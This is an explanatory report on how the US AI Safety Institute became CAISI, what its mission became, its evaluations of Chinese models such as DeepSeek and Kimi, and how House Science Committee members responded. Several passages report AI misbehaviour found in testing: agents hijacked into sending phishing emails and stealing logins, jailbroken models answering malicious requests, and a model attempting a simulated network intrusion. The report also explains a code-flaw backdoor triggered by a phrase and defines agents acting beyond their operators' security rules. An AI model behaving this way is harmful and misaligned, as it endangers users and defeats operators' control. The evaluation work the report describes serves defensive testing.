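# How Congress responded when the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI

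## What Lutnick changed in June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks. The center tests advanced AI models and writes voluntary guidance on their security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration had set up the institute in 2023 without an act of Congress, and Congress did not vote on Lutnick's change. Members responded afterwards at hearings, through the budget and in a bill to establish the center in law.

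The office has changed its name again since then. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that on September 29, 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page for the office is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Congress did nearly all of its work on the center while it was still called CAISI.

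### The institute before June 2025

NIST develops measurements, test methods and technical standards. It is not a regulator, and companies are generally free to ignore its work unless a law or contract makes it binding. Congress had given the agency AI work well before the institute existed. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the agency to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support standards for trustworthy AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems. Neither act provided for a safety institute.

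The executive branch created the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute the same week, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom. The institute's main job was to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it can fail. Testers might give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it completes, or have biologists judge how far its answers would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Commerce also wanted the institute to develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and cooperate with similar institutes in allied countries.

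Raimondo published a fuller mission in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gives its two principles as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its three goals were to advance that science, spread good safety practice, and support the institutions and communities working on AI safety. At the time, the field had no standard metrics for frontier AI, and its testing methods were underdeveloped.

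By the fall of 2024 the institute had a consortium of about 280 members and agreements with two leading developers, and it had tested a new model before its release, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* later identified the developers as OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute and the rest of NIST had also published voluntary frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI. NIST lists a joint pre-release test with the UK's institute among its work from this period.

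The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) gave the most detailed account of the institute's job. It made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The tests were to be unclassified and to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly the capacity of an AI system to act without human direction. Where appropriate, they were also to address risks to civil rights, privacy and freedom of expression. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy.

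All of this depended on executive decisions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that without a law, the department could simply decide to change the institute's scope or eliminate it. In July 2024, fifty groups had asked the Senate Commerce Committee to authorize the institute, in a letter sent by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and two partner organizations. Congress had passed no such law when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He rescinded Biden's order that day, and three days later directed a review of everything agencies had done under it. The institute survived, but Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that it had no part in an AI summit in Paris that winter and had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting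 team.

In the House, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) oversaw the institute because the committee writes the laws that govern NIST. Its interest in the institute predates the Trump administration and was always partly critical. Soon after the institute opened, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led a bipartisan letter to NIST's director about how the institute would fund research and ensure its quality. According to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that AI safety research suffered from self-referential findings and a lack of rigorous critique, and that researchers disagreed even about the field's scope and definitions.

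### The June 3 statement, task by task

Lutnick made the change in a press release, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The statement kept the office within NIST, made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and gave it six tasks.

CAISI's first task was to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Security is narrower than safety: it usually concerns attackers, misuse and hostile states, while safety also covers accidents and unintended harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a definition from the international standards body ISO that ties safety to the protection of human life, health, property and the environment,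 whatever the source of the danger.

The center's second task was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Commerce did not define "demonstrable", but the word most naturally means that a tester should be able to show the danger in a current model, which would make more speculative risks a lower priority. The words "such as" allow the center to cover other subjects too.

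Two further tasks concerned foreign AI. CAISI was to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition. It was also to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior planted in a system and triggered by a particular input. For example, a model might write sound code for most users but insert a flaw whenever a certain phrase appears in the request.

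CAISI was also to develop evaluation methods and conduct assessments with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community. Its last task was to represent US interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. This is advocacy, an odd assignment for a measurement agency, although NIST had long taken part in international standards work.

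Lutnick justified the change by saying that others had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". He added: "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He gave no example, and it is hard to find one in the institute's published work, since its agreements, tests and guidance were all voluntary. The closest thing to compulsion in Biden's AI policy was his order's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government, and it lapsed when Trump revoked the order in January. Lutnick may have meant the tests for discrimination and bias in the October 2024 memorandum when he referred to censorship, but the same sentence of the memorandum lists freedom of expression among the things to protect.

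The next day, Carvão (2025), a technology policy fellow at Harvard, called the wording "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. A week later, NIST (2025) prepared a slide for its advisory committee that repeated the center's role as a contact point and its place within the agency but left out the passage on censorship.

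The word "safety" may have been dropped late in the process. On May 29, five days before the announcement, Axios cited two unnamed sources as saying that the new name would be Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. The final release uses "safety" only in the institute's old name.

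### The old and new missions side by side

The table compares the June 3 tasks with the 2023 announcement, the May 2024 strategic vision and the October 2024 memorandum. "Dropped" means only that a task is missing from the June 3 list. Lutnick did not forbid the center from working on any of these subjects.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 3, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
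| Contact with developers | Government's primary contact for voluntary testing | Industry's primary contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Voluntary, unclassified tests | Voluntary agreements and unclassified tests | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | Coordination on testing | Coordination on methods and assessments | Kept |
| Guidance and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus voluntary standards | Kept for security, dropped for safety |
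| Science of AI safety | First of three strategic goals | Absent | Dropped |
| System autonomy | A risk to test for | Absent | Dropped |
| Civil rights, privacy and bias | Risks to test for where appropriate | Absent | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent | Dropped |
| Allied safety institutes | Joint work and coordination | Absent | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Absent | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence | Added |
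| Foreign regulation | Absent | Opposition to "burdensome" rules | Added |

At least one of the dropped tasks continued in practice. NIST lists a later joint exercise between CAISI and its British counterpart, which by then had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The press release was a statement of priorities, so the center's staff could continue work it omitted, but they could no longer point to a published mission when someone questioned that work.

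### A change of priorities, or the same work under a new name?

Outside commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a move from AI governance concerned with long-term risk and public accountability to governance that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. They accept that a focus on security has merits, since security problems are well documented and measurable. But they worry that it is too narrow, whereas a commitment to safety would also cover long-term and catastrophic risks that are harder to measure.

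Much of the table fits this account. The scientific goal at the head of the 2024 mission is gone, and so are system autonomy and civil rights. Autonomy matters most for this argument because it is the only item in Biden's list of security tests that concerns what an AI system might do by itself, rather than what a person might do with it. The two added subjects both concern international competition.

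Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. They connect the new mission to OpenAI's March 2025 request that the government reimagine the institute as a single "front door" for industry, but Biden had already given it that role five months earlier. The White House fact sheet on his memorandum, archived by the American Presidency Project, calls the institute industry's "primary port of contact", almost the phrase that Lutnick's department would use. Carvão and colleagues also analyzed 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy and found that 41% of Big Tech submissions favored acceleration, while close to 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures are reasonable evidence of what organized groups wanted, but they are little evidence of what Lutnick did to this office, because the comment period covered AI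 policy in general and closed in March, before the renaming.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, took nearly the opposite view. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie published for the group, quotes its president, Brad Carson, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited both parties with supporting the work and pointed to the center's focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. ARI wanted Congress to protect the institute and had helped organize the July 2024 letter asking the Senate to authorize it, so it had good reason to stress what the two parties had in common.

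Even so, the first three rows of the table support Carson. The center kept the institute's relationship with developers, its voluntary method and its three main subjects for testing. It kept most of the "core mission" if that is defined by the October 2024 memorandum, which emphasized national security, but much less if it is defined by the May 2024 strategic vision, which emphasized the science of safety.

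In the second renaming, in 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout the list of tasks, made small edits to the references to its own laboratories, and otherwise kept all six tasks almost word for word. Lutnick's changes in June 2025 went further than this. He kept the testing program but narrowed its stated purpose, and he added work on foreign rivals that the institute's published mission had not included. "Same core work" is therefore a fair description of the testing but not of the mission as a whole.

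Carson and Axios both thought money would matter more than the name. Carson said lawmakers now needed to give CAISI sufficient resources and authority, and Axios noted that the administration had proposed cutting NIST's budget along with many others. A member of Congress could strongly oppose cuts at NIST without objecting to Lutnick's list of tasks.

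## What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI, and what the center did

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, President Trump published a national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, that gave CAISI many more tasks. The administration calls the plan a "roadmap", and it is not binding by itself. According to AI Law Wiki, it contains 90 policy actions and is not an executive order, though a January 2025 order had required officials to write it. The plan also provides no funding. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to expand the center, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the plan's "AI readiness" tasks alone, several times the center's budget.

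### Sixteen recommendations

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full text is in AGORA's online archive, mentions CAISI in 17 recommendations. The White House printed one of them twice, so there are 16 different tasks. CAISI leads four, shares the lead on four, and only takes part or gives advice on the other eight.

The table compares each task with Lutnick's June 3 list and with public results through early December 2026. "None listed" means NIST's list of the center's news has no entry on the subject.

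| Task in the plan | CAISI's role | On the June 3 list? | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks, with their developers | Leads | Yes | No separate report on a US model |
| Assess adversaries' AI, including for backdoors | Leads | Yes | Six reports on Chinese models |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads | No | Results in 2025, none in the 2026 DeepSeek and Kimi reports |
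| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | Leads | No | None listed |
| Publish guidance for agencies' own evaluations | Shares lead | Partly | General drafts on evaluation |
| Help US developers protect their technology | Shares lead | Partly | A 2025 notice of work with developers |
| Write standards for high-security data centers | Shares lead | No | None listed |
| Bring AI into incident response | Shares lead | No | Workshop, report and ten practices |
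| Research interpretability, control and robustness | Joins | No | None listed |
| Organize a hackathon to test AI systems | Joins | No | None listed |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Joins | Partly | None listed |
| Set up a center for sharing AI threat information | Joins | No | None listed |
| Write an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Advises | No | None listed |
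| Update the government's cyber incident playbooks | Advises | No | None listed |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Joins | No | Two directors gone within four months |
| Build and maintain national security evaluations | Joins | Yes | Private benchmarks and a chemistry test |

If work led by another agency is missing from NIST's list, that is only weak evidence that it wasn't done. The Department of Homeland Security would probably announce the threat-sharing center itself, and intelligence on foreign projects would be secret. The absence of the meetings from the list is stronger evidence that they didn't happen, because CAISI was supposed to convene them, with outside researchers present.

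Much of the testing work came almost unchanged from Lutnick's statement. The White House added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the cyber, biological and chemical risks he had named, and it also added a test for Communist Party talking points.

The plan also restored part of what Lutnick had left out. It describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict, a serious problem where lives are at stake. It therefore called for CAISI to join the National Science Foundation in a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program covers interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against inputs designed to make it fail. This work is close to the science of AI safety that came first in the institute's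 2024 mission, although CAISI is only a junior partner. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the plan's actions in this area would probably help make frontier AI more secure.

In the AI Action Plan, the White House did not restore civil rights and bias to CAISI's work. It told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. It assigned the campaign against burdensome foreign rules to the State and Commerce Departments without mentioning CAISI.

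### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its best-known result under the plan, an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including public ones and private ones the center had built with universities and federal agencies.

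The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The security gaps were much larger. One test gave AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than agents built on American frontier models. Some of the agents that obeyed sent phishing emails or stole login details in a simulation. When the center used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American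 models.

These are good reasons not to trust DeepSeek's 2025 models with sensitive work, but the data don't fully support some of the release's claims. NIST's summary gives only ratios for hijacking and propaganda, so a reader cannot tell how often either problem occurred. The jailbreaking figure comes from one technique. NIST also concluded that DeepSeek lagged on cost, because one American model did similar work for 35% less on average. This is weak evidence for a general claim, and the center found nearly the opposite when it tested a newer DeepSeek model in 2026.

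The summary contains no finding about backdoors, although the White House had specifically asked for one. The hijacking test measures only how easily an outsider can mislead a model, so it does not show whether a model has a backdoor. Lutnick nevertheless said in the release that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this time it published how often the model agreed with Communist Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in December 2025, put the rate at about 26% when the model was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The center had enlarged its set of questions since September, so the two reports' scores are not comparable.

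In April 2026, the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains the method, which comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the ability scores on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than 90% of the time.

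DeepSeek's own figures show V4 performing about as well as American models that were only about two months old. The disagreement is mostly about which benchmarks to use. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult science questions (90% against 91%) and beat it on one mathematics contest (97% against 92%). It scored lower on abstract reasoning puzzles (46% against 63%), hacking exercises (32% against 46%) and translating software between programming languages (44% against 60%).

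CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look bad. It had also kept the software test private, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on the answers, but outsiders cannot check the result. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the center wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It appeared in July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot's deadline for making it downloadable. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards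 did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so a real company would usually be harder to break into. NIST also lists reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Neither the V4 report nor the K3 report includes results on party talking points. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick about the omission in August. He quoted the Action Plan's instruction and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. But the plan tells the center to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so CAISI could have run the tests without publishing the results.

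### American models and developer agreements

The House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models in a charter for its January 2026 hearing. Nearly all the public results are about foreign models. American models appear mainly for comparison, and NIST's list includes no separate report on an American model since the AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

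By the spring of 2026 the center had added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website describing these agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal does not show that the agreements ended. NIST also lists a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government is buying.

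A February 2025 agreement with the company Scale AI produced a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous. The result points to weak safeguards across the industry, although Scale sells testing services and has an interest in showing a need for testing.

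Unpublished tests may well account for most of CAISI's work with American developers. The agreements are voluntary, and a company can receive its results privately before releasing a model. If the company fixes a flaw or delays a release in response, outsiders learn of it only when the company or the government discloses it. The DeepSeek and Kimi reports record no changes by the Chinese developers.

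### Guidance and incident response

Most of the center's guidance is about how to test AI well. NIST sought comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026, and other documents cover the statistics of model testing and the monitoring of AI after release. NIST followed on November 24 with a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. Federal agencies can use all of this, but the White House had asked for more specific guidance on testing AI for each agency's own mission and for compliance with existing law.

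Incident response is the clearest case of a new task in the plan leading to published work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop on May 14, began with the plan's paragraph on the subject. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the results in November and also cited the plan as the reason for the work.

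In October the center had already issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers on monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity, preserving evidence and notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. This definition covers much of system autonomy, which Lutnick had left off his list, but the guidance treats it as a cybersecurity problem.

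### Leadership and the reported halt to publication

The center lost two directors in 2026. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and, citing press reports, an ouster in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting head.

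Control over cyber testing also shifted. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later, the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center continue its work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. He argued that public findings help American developers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

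The center still published some work after the halt, including the Kimi K3 report, both GLM reports, and the October and November guidance. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, therefore goes too far in saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The story also cites two unnamed former officials who said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees or the industry could influence the center's findings.

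The Action Plan directed federal agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. The Associated Press described CAISI as "tiny" and said it had lost staff, but without a headcount it is hard to judge whether new hires have made up for the departures. CAISI still had no permanent director in November 2026.

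## What House Science members said and asked

Members of the House Science Committee said much more about NIST's funding and staff than about Lutnick's changes to the AI Safety Institute. A limited search found no public statement on the renaming by any committee member between June and December 2025, but it could have missed comments made in interviews or on social media. The fullest public exchange about CAISI came in January 2026, when a White House official testified before a subcommittee.

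### Letters about NIST's staff

Democrats on the committee began protesting cuts at NIST months before the renaming. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), NIST was preparing in February 2025 to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programs. In March, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Craig Burkhardt, the agency's acting head, that they feared DOGE would "slash and burn" NIST's core functions, and urged him to protect the work Congress had authorized.

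A second letter went to Lutnick on April 2. Democrats April McClain Delaney of Maryland, Zoe Lofgren of California and Joe Neguse of Colorado led it, according to Office of Rep. McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025). They asked how the planned layoffs would affect each campus, office and project, and wanted an answer by April 16, according to MyMCMedia's *Congressional Democrats Protest Firings at NIST in Gaithersburg*. The letter mentioned 70 probationary workers who had already lost their jobs. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) put the number at 73.

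Both letters predate the June announcement, so they cannot be objections to it. After the announcement, Democrats still wrote about NIST's other programs. In December 2025, Lofgren and Stevens (2025) asked for a briefing on SMART USA, a chip-manufacturing institute in North Carolina whose $285 million award the Commerce Department had just canceled. In February 2026, Lofgren and McClain Delaney questioned a reported three-year limit on foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at NIST (House Science Committee Democrats, *Science Democrats Concerned Over Reports of Problematic NIST Policy for Foreign Researchers*, 2026).

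### Republican praise for the center

On January 14, 2026, the Research and Technology Subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan. Its only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who coordinates the plan across the government. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so Kratsios does not run it. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) is a lightly edited record of the whole session.

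Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, praised the center's DeepSeek report and called the center a "critical hub for technical AI expertise". He also announced a bill to establish the center in law and gave two reasons. The first was that agencies regulating particular industries could share its evaluation methods instead of each inventing its own. The second was that the work needed continuity. Obernolte said that Biden's institute and Trump's center had performed "many of the same functions", and that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency for a long-term job.

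He then asked Kratsios whether Congress needed to codify the center. Kratsios called it "a very important part of the larger AI agenda" but did not answer yes or no. He said it should focus on AI standards, because standards are what NIST does well.

The two men also described the renaming differently. Obernolte stressed what had stayed the same, which suited his argument for a permanent body. Kratsios called the change from a safety institute to one "focused on standards and innovation" a big, important step. Kratsios gave no reason for avoiding the question, but he might have done so because a statute would make it harder for this administration or a later one to reshape the office again.

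Brian Babin of Texas, the full committee's Republican chairman, also supported the center's work. He said the Action Plan would empower CAISI and the Department of Homeland Security to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure, and he listed independent model evaluations among the subjects the committee could legislate on. His question about NIST concerned the agency's AI risk framework, which the White House wanted revised. Kratsios replied that political rhetoric "devalues and corrupts" NIST's scientific work. Neither man mentioned that civil rights and bias had disappeared from the center's published mission in June 2025.

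### What the Democrats asked

Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties questioned Kratsios about NIST and CAISI. Members of both parties did ask about NIST, but only Obernolte asked about CAISI by name.

Haley Stevens of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a former NIST employee, talked mostly about money. She said the fiscal 2026 budget had "slashed" NIST's funding by $325 million and was eliminating 500 jobs in its laboratory programs, which would hinder its AI work. This made the cuts sound as if they had already happened, but her written text, *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan* (Stevens, 2026), attributed them to the president's budget request, which Congress did not adopt. She used her question time to defend a NIST program that helps small manufacturers,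 and Kratsios promised only to discuss it with Lutnick.

Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said NIST had fired more than 400 employees and asked how the administration could recruit technologists while dismissing so many. Kratsios called these separate issues, said he was "not familiar with the particular firings at NIST", and defended the general idea of fitting agencies' staff to their goals. Subramanyam gave no source for his figure, which is much closer to the 497 dismissals planned in February 2025 than to the 73 that Axios had confirmed by March. It may include later firings or resignations.

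He also asked what the government should do to reduce the risks of AI without banning products. Kratsios said he saw "a very important role for NIST and CAISI" in the science of testing models, so that people could trust the ones they use. This was his clearest statement that day that the center had a part in reducing risk, though he presented testing mainly as a way to encourage adoption.

George Whitesides of California asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was probably irresponsible to have no plan for it. This risk had dropped out of the center's published mission. Kratsios thought the government should fund research on the problem but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms" that nobody had demonstrated. Lutnick had used similar language in June 2025 when he told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks". Kratsios's warning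 hardly applies to CAISI's own testing, which is voluntary and regulates nobody. Whitesides did not ask whether the center should test for recursive self-improvement.

Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, wanted NIST to bring companies together on standards for AI agents that deal with one another. He counted at least six competing standards and said users needed rules on privacy, record-keeping and binding contracts. Kratsios said his team had recently discussed the same idea, and he offered to follow up.

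Lofgren, the full committee's senior Democrat, said the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" and accused the administration of failing to act even on the risks the plan did cover, such as deepfakes. She could have cited CAISI as an example, since the June 2025 task list had omitted the institute's work on authenticating AI-generated content, but she did not mention the center. She considered Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, which directs the Justice Department to sue states and threatens their federal broadband money, unconstitutional. In her prepared text, Lofgren (2026) added that the government should encourage states to experiment while there is no federal framework.

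Don Beyer of Virginia, the last questioner, came closest among the Democrats to giving an opinion on the renaming. He said "we were pleased" that Trump had continued to support NIST's efforts and "the Safety Center, CAISI now". He seems to have regarded it as the same office under another name. Then he, too, turned to state laws, pointing out that the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium on them.

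### Too much testing of frontier models?

Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced the READ AI Models Act with Obernolte. The bill would have NIST develop a standard, voluntary format for documenting a model's performance, safety and risks. McBride compared the documents to nutrition labels and asked Kratsios whether they would help. He said such ideas were worth looking at, but complained of "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models".

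He said that most businesses would use models fine-tuned, or further trained, on specialized data that the frontier models had never seen. A bank, a hospital and a farm would each need a way to test its own version. He said the "greatest work that NIST could do" was to develop the science of measurement for these tests.

Kratsios made this complaint in response to McBride's question about standards, and introduced it as what came to mind when he thought about AI standards. It appears to conflict with the Action Plan, which put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks. But the plan also calls for better evaluation science and for guidance that agencies can use in their own tests. Kratsios did not propose ending the frontier tests, and he had not objected earlier in the hearing when Obernolte praised one of them.

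The administration's next budget also suggests that the remark was not a change of policy. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the background paper for a July hearing, describes an April 2026 request to raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million was for evaluating American and foreign AI systems and $5 million was for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models.

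Still, Kratsios clearly had different priorities from the plan. He had already told Obernolte that standards were "the focus that they should have", and "they" included CAISI. He has a good practical point, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so a test of the original may be a poor guide to the modified version. But the security tests are meant to find dangerous abilities in hacking or biology. These are likely to appear first in the most capable models, and a hospital checking its diagnostic software would have no reason to look for them.

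In the January exchange, Kratsios was arguing about which models deserve attention, and he did not suggest keeping results secret. His remark may have looked like an early sign after the reported halt to publication in June 2026, but nothing in the exchange links the two.

### Name, mission, resources and state laws

The table sorts the main statements at the January hearing by subject. "Mission" covers remarks about the work of CAISI or NIST and about federal policy on AI risk. A dash means the member said nothing relevant.

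| Member | Name | Mission | Resources | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) | – | Praises CAISI and wants it in law | – | Wants separate federal and state roles |
| Babin (R) | – | Supports model evaluation and cyber defense | – | – |
| Rouzer (R) | – | – | – | Suggests the lack of federal preemption slows innovation |
| Webster (R) | – | Asks about US influence on international standards | – | – |
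| Stevens (D) | – | – | Objects to proposed NIST cuts | – |
| Subramanyam (D) | – | Asks about reducing AI risk | Objects to NIST firings | – |
| McBride (D) | – | Wants standard model documentation | – | – |
| Whitesides (D) | – | Wants a plan for self-improving AI | Objects to science cuts | – |
| Foster (D) | – | Wants standards for AI agents | – | – |
| Foushee (D) | – | – | Objects to loss of the chip institute | Asks what Trump's order means by "truthful" AI output |
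| Lofgren (D) | – | Says the Action Plan neglects risk | – | Objects to Trump's order |
| Rivas (D) | – | – | – | Objects to Trump's order |
| Beyer (D) | Uses old and new names without objecting | Pleased that support for CAISI continued | – | Objects to Trump's order |

No member criticized the new name or the list of tasks Lutnick had given the center. Democrats objected most strongly to the treatment of NIST's staff and budget and to the order on state laws, but a member could raise both objections and still fully support CAISI.

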